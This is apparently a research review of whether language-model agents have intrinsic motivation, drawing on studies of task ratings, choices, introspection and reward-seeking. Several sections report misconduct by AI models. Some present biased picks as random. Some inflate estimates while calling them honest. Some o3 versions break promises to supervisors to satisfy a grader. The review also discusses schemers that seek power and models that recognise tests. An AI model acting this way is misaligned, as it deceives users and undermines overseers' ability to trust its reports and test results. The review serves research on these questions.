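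The proposal is a request for $15,000 to $60,000 and has no results. It usefully specifies that it would count against the thesis if every apparent goal turned out to come from a recorded input or from noise.

Training is also an input, but it doesn't appear in the agents' logs. If training has made a model inclined to tidy up files, an agent that tidies without being asked will seem to have invented a goal that came from training. Even if an agent did invent a goal, that wouldn't settle whether it meets the psychological criteria for intrinsic motivation, because setting a goal oneself is not the same as endorsing it.

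### Thermostats and curious children

A consistent goal is not sufficient for intrinsic motivation, because even a thermostat has one. Suppose a room is too cold as often as it is too warm, and the thermostat always switches the heating on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. It has the same kind of choice as the mouse and always makes the right one, so it scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always gets the cheese. An email can't change the thermostat's target temperature either.

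A test that required the same aim in many different settings would exclude a device as simple as the thermostat, but not the man who jogs out of shame. He may run on holiday, in the rain and against his friends' advice, and still be extrinsically motivated. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a similar worry about capable AI systems, which might behave well because it serves some other aim.

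Intrinsic motivation doesn't require consistent goals either. A child who finds a ball that changes colour may play with it all morning and ignore it by the evening. She was intrinsically motivated while she played, and White expected effectance to fade in this way. A test that required her to still want the ball in the evening would exclude a typical case of curiosity.

The child can fairly be described as consistent, because she wanted something new in the morning and still does in the evening. The mouse that alternates between the ends of its corridor is consistent in the same way. But psychologists who use the free-choice test or the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory ask about a particular activity, and interest in that activity can be intrinsic without lasting. If the tester may also redescribe the goal until the behaviour looks consistent, almost any agent will pass.

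Goal consistency is a better match for what SDT calls integrated regulation, in which a person has reconciled an aim with her other values. If care with evidence has become part of who the epidemiologist is, we should expect her to show it at work, in an argument with her brother and when a sponsor would prefer a different result. A thermostat has only one aim, so it has nothing to reconcile. A test for integration would therefore need an agent with several aims that sometimes conflict. Researchers could then check whether the agent settles the conflicts in a similar way in different situations, and whether it revises an aim that doesn't fit the others. An agent that did both would have something like values, but not necessarily intrinsic motivation.

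## What language models report, choose and put effort into

A language model, unlike a thermostat or a fruit fly, will answer when asked whether it likes what it is doing. Several groups of researchers have asked models this question and compared the answers with which tasks the models choose and how well they do them.

### Rating 1,305 tasks

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks, derived from 264 broader ones. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. The tasks included explaining code, planning a holiday and counting from 1 to 1 billion. Some were physical actions that no language model can perform, and others were illegal or unethical. For each task, the model gave a short explanation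 and a number from 1 to 100 (the paper's results describe the scale as 0 to 100).

The ratings covered the whole scale and were stable. Each model rated every task twice in separate sessions, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Llama's two ratings of a task typically differed by 16 points, while the other models' differed by about 5. The category of a task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. The models rated coding tasks high, using words like "fun" and "eager" in their explanations, and repetitive tasks low, using words like "tedious" and "meh".

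The models also rated each task for interest, challenge, value, confidence in their ability and fear of doing badly. These questions resemble the scales of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, but the answers don't separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation very well. Ratings of interest and value correlated at 0.86 with each other, and each correlated above 0.9 with overall motivation. The future epidemiologist, whose motivation is extrinsic, would rate statistics high for value and low for interest, but the models seldom made that distinction. A high motivation score therefore doesn't show whether the motivation a model reports is intrinsic or extrinsic.

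### Do the ratings predict anything?

Nahum and colleagues had each model do the tasks, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including completeness, effort and creativity. The ratings each model gave beforehand had a correlation of 0.33 with the average score, which means they account for about 11% of the variation in performance. Ratings given afterwards, when the model could see its own answer, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.41. The researchers note that studies of people find links of similar size.

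Impossible tasks may explain much of even this correlation. The researchers limited answers to 1,000 tokens, so a model that starts counting to a billion is bound to get a poor score for completeness. If it also rated the task low because nobody could finish it, the rating will predict the score without any motivation. The 1,305 tasks included 169 that involved physical actions, 83 repetitive or exhaustive ones and 70 that a model should refuse. The correlation among tasks that the models could do would be more informative.

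The evidence from choices is better. Nahum and colleagues drew 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told each model to choose one task from a pair and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, the task it chose had a rating about 12 points higher, on average, than the one it rejected. The ratings came from separate sessions, so the model wasn't just trying to be consistent with what it had said earlier in the conversation.

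The strength of the link between ratings and choices varied a lot between models. Assuming that a model chooses each of two equally rated tasks half the time, the researchers' fitted curves imply that a 10-point difference in ratings raises the probability of choosing the higher-rated task to about 75% for GPT-4o but only 55% for Llama. The models never did the tasks they chose in this experiment, because the program stopped them where the answer would have begun. They had no information about this cutoff when they chose, so their choices were still more than answers to a hypothetical question.

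### Promises, threats and discouragement

The researchers then put one of ten short prefixes in front of each task, eight meant to motivate and two meant to discourage. One motivating prefix promised a $1,000 reward for success. Others threatened a punishment or a loss of money, appealed to guilt or a higher purpose, or gave encouragement. The discouraging prefixes described the task as meaningless or the effort as futile. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the prefixes.

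| Prefix | Reported motivation before the task | Judged performance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.34 |
| Promise of money | 82.4 | 5.22 |
| Threat of losing money | 91.3 | 5.18 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 |
| Futile effort | 68.1 | 5.16 |
| Meaningless task | 55.5 | 5.00 |

All eight motivating prefixes raised the average motivation rating, but none raised average performance. The models performed worst when threatened with punishment, even though they reported being much more motivated then than when told the task was meaningless.

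Nahum and colleagues prefer not to average across models, because the models responded differently. But the motivating prefixes do no better when each model is considered separately. In the researchers' figures, overall performance rose significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of prefix and model (Gemini with the competition prefix) and fell significantly in 28. The effort score rose in five.

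The researchers conclude that motivation is a "coherent construct" that organises the models' behaviour. Their results support this only in part. The models perform better on tasks they rate higher, but when a prefix raises the ratings, performance usually stays the same or falls. If the ratings measured something that made the models work harder, performance should have risen with them in both cases. Discouraging prefixes lowered both ratings and performance, but the models may have written less because a prefix saying that effort is pointless implies that a shorter answer is acceptable.

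Prefixes strongly affected which task the models chose. When only one of the two tasks came with a promise of money, the models chose it 81% of the time on average, and Mistral chose it 95% of the time. The models chose a task described as futile only 12.5% of the time. So a described reward can influence which task a model picks without improving its performance on that task.

The $1,000 existed only in the prompt, and no model received anything or had any way to spend money. The researchers also never gave a reward and then withdrew it, so the experiment can't show whether the undermining effect occurs in language models.

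Nahum and colleagues came close to a test of this. They asked the model how motivated it was to do a similar task, but only after tasks without a prefix. If they had also asked this after a task with promised money, and said that the next one would be unpaid, they would have had a crude version of Deci's third session. They also collected separate ratings of interest with every prefix, but the paper doesn't compare them. If the promise of money raised overall motivation but lowered interest, that would be much closer to what SDT describes.

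### What people expect of models

In a further experiment, Nahum and colleagues compared the models' ratings for 60 of the tasks with the expectations of 162 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants judged how motivated a typical person would be to do each task, assuming the person was able to. The others judged how motivated an AI system would be.

The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what people expected of models. These two sets of expectations were not significantly correlated with each other (−0.13), so the ratings followed two different patterns at once. For example, participants expected people, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. Although the models couldn't physically do the work, they reported high motivation to volunteer.

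These are people's guesses about a typical person, not reports of their own motivation. The comparison therefore shows that the models' ratings resemble common beliefs about what people like, which one would expect a model to learn from text.

### Choosing a task and having to do it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They normally let the models carry out the option they chose. In the first experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting alphabetically and writing Roman numerals), and others were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

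A model might choose the shorter version only because it prefers to write less. The researchers therefore estimated, for each kind of task, the probability of choosing the shorter version at a given length:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* log₂ *T*))),

where *T* is the number of tokens that the shorter version normally takes, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the model's choices. They averaged this probability over a range of lengths and subtracted the result for creative tasks from the result for tedious ones. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative tasks of equal length would have a gap of 0.3. The gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83.

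Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and argue that developers are unlikely to have trained it into models on purpose, since they want models that do dull work. But the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, have right answers. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 and only a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. A model that had learned to avoid mistakes would choose the shorter list even if it found nothing tedious. An experiment with tasks that are dull but impossible to get wrong, such as copying out one word, would help distinguish these explanations.

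In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. To produce the rest, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to write questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of Quora questions. Requests for product recommendations or ethical judgments were unpopular with all 20 models. The most and least popular categories were typically over 600 points apart on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, which means that a model would choose a question from the more popular one about 97% of the time.

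This preference is strong, but it may not be for leisure. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues suspect comes from training on human approval. If so, the avoidance has little to do with interest in the questions, and a person who avoided them to stay popular would be extrinsically motivated.

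A forced choice between two tasks can't show that a model wants to do either, so some tests let the model opt out. According to the online post *do llms have stable preferences*, the welfare assessment in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude 4 included this option and gave it a rating of zero. A negative rating for a task therefore means that the model would rather opt out than do it. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's tests cover only its own models and five features of a task, including difficulty and urgency.

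*Social Priors* (2026) uses the same zero point and also varies who benefits. The model is told either that a user needs the result, that nobody will read it, or that it would be doing the task for its own interest. This design comes closest to the first psychological criterion because it removes one obvious separable result without changing the activity. If a model were told that nobody would read its poem and still chose to write it rather than do nothing, it would at least not be choosing it for a reader's sake.

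Another way to test a preference is to see whether an agent will give something up for it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), agents read letters in a setting where some choices earned more coins than others. One model sometimes passed up an option that would have let it read letters more efficiently. But the researchers concede that in some cases models may only have been choosing between more coins and fewer.

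### Free time

Wang and colleagues also gave their models something like Deci's free-choice period. They told each one that it had some free time and collected 20 essays and 20 sessions in which it could run programs, search the web and read pages. Each session lasted at most ten turns, and the model could end it sooner.

The essays were very similar. Another language model classified 336 of the 400 as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. The models differed more when they had tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run simple simulations of artificial life, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more tools and more of their turns, whereas weaker ones often got confused and stopped early, so greater activity may reflect skill with the tools as much as enthusiasm.

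*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents for longer, with no task and a memory that persisted between cycles. Each agent settled into one of three patterns: building projects, investigating itself methodically, or developing philosophical ideas.

These experiments show what models do without an assigned task, but they aren't quite free-choice tests, because the models had no earlier activity to return to. An experimenter could fix this by giving a model a puzzle to work on, then telling it that the task is over and the next ten turns are its own. The words "free time" are also a prompt, and a model may respond by imitating the many accounts people have written of how thoughtful writers spend theirs. The difference between the essays and the tool sessions suggests that what models do depends a lot on the form of the invitation.

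### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues measured orderly preferences in language models, but a preference that affected only answers to questions about preferences would hardly count as a motive. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether such preferences make models write better. They asked seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, each as an entry in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving people of a certain nationality from a fatal illness. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without knowing which prompt had produced which.

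| Comparison | How often the first text won | Clear effects, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging to do well against no urging | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 28 cases come from testing seven models on four tasks each. The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the work, even when the difference in preference was larger. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Simply urging a model to do well had a large effect, so the models could evidently write better and the judges could detect it.

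Consequences did have some effect on the models. When winning would fund something harmful, the text beat one with no stated consequence only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers probably train models to oppose, so the low win rate may be a milder form of refusal.

The result is good evidence against treating these rankings as desires in the ordinary sense. But it concerns extrinsic motivation, since the sponsor's donation is separate from the writing itself. A novelist who writes because she loves it wouldn't necessarily write better if her publisher promised to plant trees. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model works harder on tasks it rates as interesting.

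Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute obtained a similar but less uniform result in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 entities a user might donate to. The rankings predicted the models' donation advice, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models were also more likely to refuse to give advice about entities they ranked lower.

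The researchers also tested whether preferences affected performance by telling the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. On longer, multi-step tasks, the researchers found no effect.

In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models rated leisure activities and were then asked, in a separate conversation, to pick one of two at random for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activity they had rated higher, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to make a random choice. They mostly presented their picks as random.

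In another test, a user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that an estimate above a certain threshold would send money to a good cause. Many models gave estimates that favoured the good cause. Claude models often revised their figure until it was above the threshold, while summaries of their reasoning described the estimate as honest.

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but an essay in that study helps somebody only if it wins a competition, whereas a completed transfer goes directly to the recipient, just as a giraffe estimate directly determines the donation. Models may act on a preference when their output directly produces the result, but not when they would have to do generally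 better work to achieve a distant one. This would fit most of these findings, though nobody has tested it by varying only how directly the work leads to the outcome.

### Three explanations of what models report

There are at least three reasons why a model might give alphabetical sorting a low rating and holiday planning a high one:

- A functional state. Something inside the network represents how attractive a task is, and it influences both the rating and what the model does. A change in this state should then change ratings, choices and perhaps effort together.
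- Imitation. The model has learned how people write about tasks and answers accordingly. Its ratings should then follow human tastes, even where these make little sense for a language model.
- Training to sound willing. Feedback has favoured eager answers. Ratings should then be high for anything that a helpful assistant ought to do, whatever people think of the task, and eagerness needn't come with better work.

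The third explanation is incomplete, because a model that had only learned to sound willing would not have called a legitimate task tedious. The low ratings for repetitive work are also evidence against it. But it does explain why the ratings are generally high, averaging 75, and why a threat of punishment could make the models report more motivation while performing worse.

Imitation explains the animal shelter better than the other two explanations. It also explains why the promise of $1,000 attracts a system that has no use for money. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models learn human tastes from text in the first stage of training, and learn what people expect of an AI system in the later stages. This would explain the two separate correlations in their study. Giving a model the same questions before and after the later training could test this. Wang and colleagues list the lack of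 this comparison as a limitation of their own work.

The ratings predict decisions made in separate conversations, which could be explained by either a functional state or imitation. A model that imitates how a bored person writes can also imitate how that person chooses, and pick the shorter list. Betley and colleagues' results are harder to explain by imitation, because a preference had an effect even though the user had asked for a random choice or an accurate number. However, people who are asked to choose at random are often biased too, and a model could have learned that from them.

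The explanations are also compatible with each other. Learning to imitate people may have given a network an internal representation of how appealing a task is, which then guides its choices. Choices and ratings alone can't establish whether such a representation exists, so some researchers have begun to look inside the network.

### Whether reports depend on what they describe

A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, a type of neural network, only because it was trained to. The paper therefore requires an introspective report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes changed. The state must also influence the report from inside the network, so a model that reads its own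 lively answer and concludes that it was motivated doesn't meet this condition. This is a reason to put less weight on the ratings that Nahum and colleagues collected after the tasks.

Researchers use concept injection to test whether a model's self-reports are grounded in its internal activity. They find the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, add it to the network while the model is doing something else, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Models can identify the concept only some of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes the internal activity while keeping the visible text the same, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

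*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, concludes that the wider evidence is mixed. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on records of that behaviour. The first model predicted better, which suggests that it had some information that its behaviour didn't reveal. In another experiment, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found a similar result for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models were no better at reporting their own temperature than at reporting another model's.

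Training a model to report on itself may not solve the problem. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on correct reports taught models to rely on clues correlated with the internal signal they were supposed to report, rather than on the signal itself. Reports became more accurate in unfamiliar cases when the researchers altered the signal during training and had the model report the altered value. A developer who trained a model to give plausible accounts of its interests could easily get reports based on such clues.

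Two projects apply these methods to preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether the same internal mechanism produces a model's choices and its reports about them, using 32 pairs of specially trained models. The online article *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fits a utility function to a model's choices among 10,000 tasks and looks for a pattern of activity that predicts it. If the model likes mathematics, for instance, such a pattern might represent only that a task involves mathematics. The article therefore proposes changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. A pattern that represents how much the model likes a task should still predict its choices, while one that represents only the task's subject should not.

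The next step would be to strengthen or weaken that pattern directly. If strengthening it made a model rate alphabetical sorting higher, choose the longer list and sort it more carefully, that would be strong evidence that a functional state underlies all three. If only the rating rose, the change would have made the model describe sorting as more attractive without making it any more inclined to sort.

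## Why behaviour alone may not reveal an artificial agent's motive

A model that chooses the longer of two lists to sort may find sorting appealing, may have learned that longer answers score well, or may favour whichever option comes second. An experimenter can rule out the last explanation by swapping the order of the lists. Other explanations are much harder to rule out, and some would remain possible even if the experimenter could predict everything the model will ever do.

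### Three agents that act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They had in mind machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof works for any agent. It splits the agent into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation. Here *R* represents what the agent wants, which may differ from the reward used in training. A planner *p* turns those wants into a policy *π*, so that

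*p*(*R*) = *π*.

The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy *π* and has to infer both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*.

Suppose a robot in a free-choice period can do a puzzle or look at a magazine, and at other times can do a puzzle or go to its charger. It always does the puzzle. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | What the robot wants | How it chooses |
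|---|---|---|
| It likes puzzles | Puzzle 1, anything else 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| It hates puzzles and plans perfectly badly | Puzzle −1, anything else 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| It wants nothing | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule: do the puzzle |

One can construct all three for any policy, since a reward function can always assign 1 to what the agent does and 0 to everything else. For a man who digs ditches for wages, such a function would reward the digging and not the money, so he would seem to dig for the sake of digging.

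Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including a devaluation test or an offer of money, so further tests don't help. If the robot stops doing puzzles when its battery is low, the fixed rule becomes "do the puzzle unless the battery is low".

The natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every account has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself, and the three accounts in the table are hardly any longer. The fixed rule needs only the policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Turning a lover of puzzles into a hater who plans badly takes two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that an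 account people would find sensible is longer than these, because it has to specify exactly when and how far the agent acts against its own interests. Simplicity would then favour the silly accounts. (The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen account short.)

### Assumptions that would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't get these assumptions from observation. People routinely make them about each other and mostly agree on them, which is why they assume that someone who keenly solves puzzles likes puzzles, rather than hating them and having terrible judgement.

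Researchers usually assume that an agent makes mistakes at random but tends to choose what it values more. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models relies on this assumption. It rules out from the start an agent that hates puzzles but tends to choose them. It also leads to wrong conclusions when mistakes are systematic, since an agent that regularly fails to get something will seem not to want it.

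Whether such assumptions are justified for a machine depends on how it was built. We need none for the agent that hunted worms in a small grid, because its designers wrote its planner and reward function as separate code that anyone can read. Nobody wrote a planner or a set of wants for a language model, and its network may have no separate parts that correspond to them. Training based only on behaviour would not favour the puzzle-lover over the puzzle-hater, which plans against itself, because both do the same things and earn the same reward.

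The reversed account probably matters little for a machine, because engineers can write the same program as maximising a reward or minimising a cost, and only the notation differs. It matters more for a person, since somebody who hated puzzles but couldn't stop doing them would presumably be miserable. The account on which the agent wants nothing is a more serious alternative, because a network could store a suitable response to each kind of request without weighing the options against each other.

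We can defend the assumption that other people like things as we do by pointing to our shared biology. But a language model could have learned to say that it likes things by imitating people, so such talk is a poor reason to assume that it likes things as we do.

### Valuing a task and valuing its reward

Knowing how an agent was trained narrows down its possible motives but doesn't settle whether it is intrinsically motivated. One robot may tidy rooms because it values tidying, and another because it wants a good score. Only the second is clearly working for a result separable from the activity, but as long as tidying always leads to a good score, both robots behave the same and training favours them equally.

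Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training rarely produces reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his view, this is because a reward only strengthens whatever processes led up to it. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the experience mostly strengthens thoughts about the friends, the shop being nearby and raising the slice to her mouth, and few of these thoughts are about reward. Similarly, if a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens recognising rubbish and carrying it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has no history of acting to get the button pressed.

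An agent trained on reward may not want reward. Many people find this hard to accept because training selects the agents that collect the most reward, but Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, and people ended up wanting pizza and friends. Turner's reply is sound. It shows that selection for reward needn't produce an agent that wants reward, but it doesn't rule out such an agent.

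Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect that training will sometimes produce agents that want reward. Wanting reward is a simple aim, and an agent that has it can do what training favours without roundabout reasoning. The same is true of several similar aims, such as wanting to be the kind of agent that training keeps. Breadth of training also matters, because working out what will score well helps on almost every task, while a love of tidying helps only where there is something to tidy. Turner himself allowed that a broad enough mixture of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward. He also limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, and said that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models.

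The behavioural selection model is an attempt to set out the possibilities. As the forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains it, one asks which patterns of thinking would cause training to select them, and finds at least three sorts:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and do well in training because that will give them power to get it.
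- Kludges want a mixture of things that tended to go with reward in training, such as pleasing the user.

Under this scheme, an agent that loved tidying for its own sake would be a kludge, and so, in effect, would a child who loves to play. Kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers all behave identically in training when they perform at their best, but their behaviour diverges when circumstances change. If tidying no longer earns a score, a tidying kludge can be expected to keep tidying, while a fitness-seeker would have no reason to. A schemer can be expected to seize an opportunity for lasting power, even if it has to neglect the task.

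According to the post, its model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI system's motives. This is a large omission from the perspective of Self-Determination Theory, because an agent that reflects could come to endorse or reject the aims it acquired in training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Waiting for circumstances to change is a slow and sometimes dangerous way to find out what an agent wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed a model's beliefs to find out how far its behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers in training.

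1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, for example OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

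If *f* is the behaviour in question, such as using single quotation marks in computer code, the result is

The measure is the rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other party doesn't, minus the rate of *f* when the other party wants *f* and the grader doesn't.

A model that cares only about the other party's wishes should have a negative gap, and a model that follows the grader should have a positive one. The second party is essential because, when the researchers changed beliefs about one party at a time in early trials, models inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing.

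The researchers applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the job finished. An early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The models also sided increasingly with the grader on coding style, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

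Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. But on three of four coding tests, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model's training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned that way. However, a method biased towards graders would also produce the same result.

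The results count against a strong version of Turner's view. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, a note in the prompt reveals that the grader rewards an even one, and the model decides to ignore the user. This is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. However, the researchers chose the transcript for its clarity, and the models had probably been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning began, a case Turner had not analysed.

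A large gap is therefore good evidence of one extrinsic motive. But it doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or to avoid being changed, since either would make it follow the grader. A gap near zero would be even harder to interpret, because a model that valued honesty would keep its promise whatever it learned about the grader, and so would a model that kept promises out of habit.

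### Whose motive it is

When Deci watched a student do puzzles, any motive behind the behaviour clearly belonged to the student. With a language model, the motive could belong to at least three things: the weights, the character the model is playing, or a single run, meaning one conversation from start to finish. Most chatbots play a helpful assistant by default, but a short instruction can make the same weights produce a very different character.

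Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, compared the tasks a model chose as its default assistant with those it chose as other characters. The preferences of one evil character correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The result of a consistency test therefore depends on whether the experimenter is testing the model as a whole or one character. Suppose a model is offered a puzzle or a poem in 20 separate conversations. It picks the puzzle in nine of the ten where it is the assistant, and in one of the ten where it plays another character. Across all 20 it picks the puzzle half the time, so it appears to have no preference, even though each character chose consistently.

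| Bearer of the motive | What the experimenter compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All 20 choices | Puzzle 50% of the time, as if by tossing a coin |
| The character | Ten choices for each character | Two steady and opposite preferences |
| The run | One choice in each conversation | Nothing to compare |

To test a single run, the experimenter would have to repeat the question within one conversation. The model could then copy its earlier answers. Arike and colleagues suspected that their simulated fund managers did this.

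Some people think of a language model as an actor, a single agent that has its own wants whichever character it plays. If that were right, those wants would belong to the weights, and the characters' preferences would be a performance. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference that stayed the same under every character and found no clear sign of one. This is only weak evidence against a single underlying agent, since they mostly used characters set up by a prompt and could have missed a subtler preference.

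The character looks like the best candidate for now, because preferences are fairly steady within a character. But characters have no clear boundaries. Gilg and colleagues found that a model told "you adore cheese" becomes more likely to choose tasks about cheese. The model's character could be the usual assistant with a new taste, or a new character. If we count a new character whenever the preferences change, every character will pass a consistency test.

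Deci's experiment also raises the question of what counts as the subject, because the same subject must receive a reward and later do without it. Training rewards changed the model's weights, but a character that someone invents in a prompt today has never received any. A payment described in one conversation exists only in that conversation.

### Agents that recognise a test

Deci's free-choice period also depended on participants believing that nobody was watching them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research with OpenAI, reported that models' increasing ability to recognise alignment tests had complicated its results.

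More recently, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's accuracy was the probability that a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

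These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. For the unprompted rate, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model openly stated a suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. But some of the apparent skill is probably sensitivity to style. In a separate check on real conversations only, the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none.

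A model that recognises a test of motivation can distort the result in either direction. It may use its "free time" for whatever it thinks a curious AI system ought to do, or it may stop trying because nothing real is at stake. Højmark and colleagues found that when the prompt mentioned what a grader wanted, some models took this for a trap and sided with the user because they expected the real graders to reward that. These models therefore appeared loyal to the user. This was one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

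### Whether a human scale measures the same thing in a model

An agent could get a misleading score even if it didn't know it was being tested, because the test may measure something else. Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Construct validity is the part of validity that concerns theory. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that the scores should behave as a theory of the property predicts, for instance by agreeing with other measures of it. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough. For example, a tape measure gives consistent readings of people's height but wouldn't be a valid test of their curiosity.

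When researchers want to compare two groups, they need measurement invariance as well, which means that the test works the same way in both. Suppose a questionnaire turns interest into a score by the rule

score = *a* + *b* × interest.

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 for people, a score of 6 indicates an interest of 5. If *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.5 for models, the same score indicates an interest of 4. If *b* were 0 for models, the score would not depend on interest. Under a weaker form of invariance, only *b* is equal in the two groups, so a one-point rise indicates the same increase in interest in both, but equal scores indicate different levels of interest.

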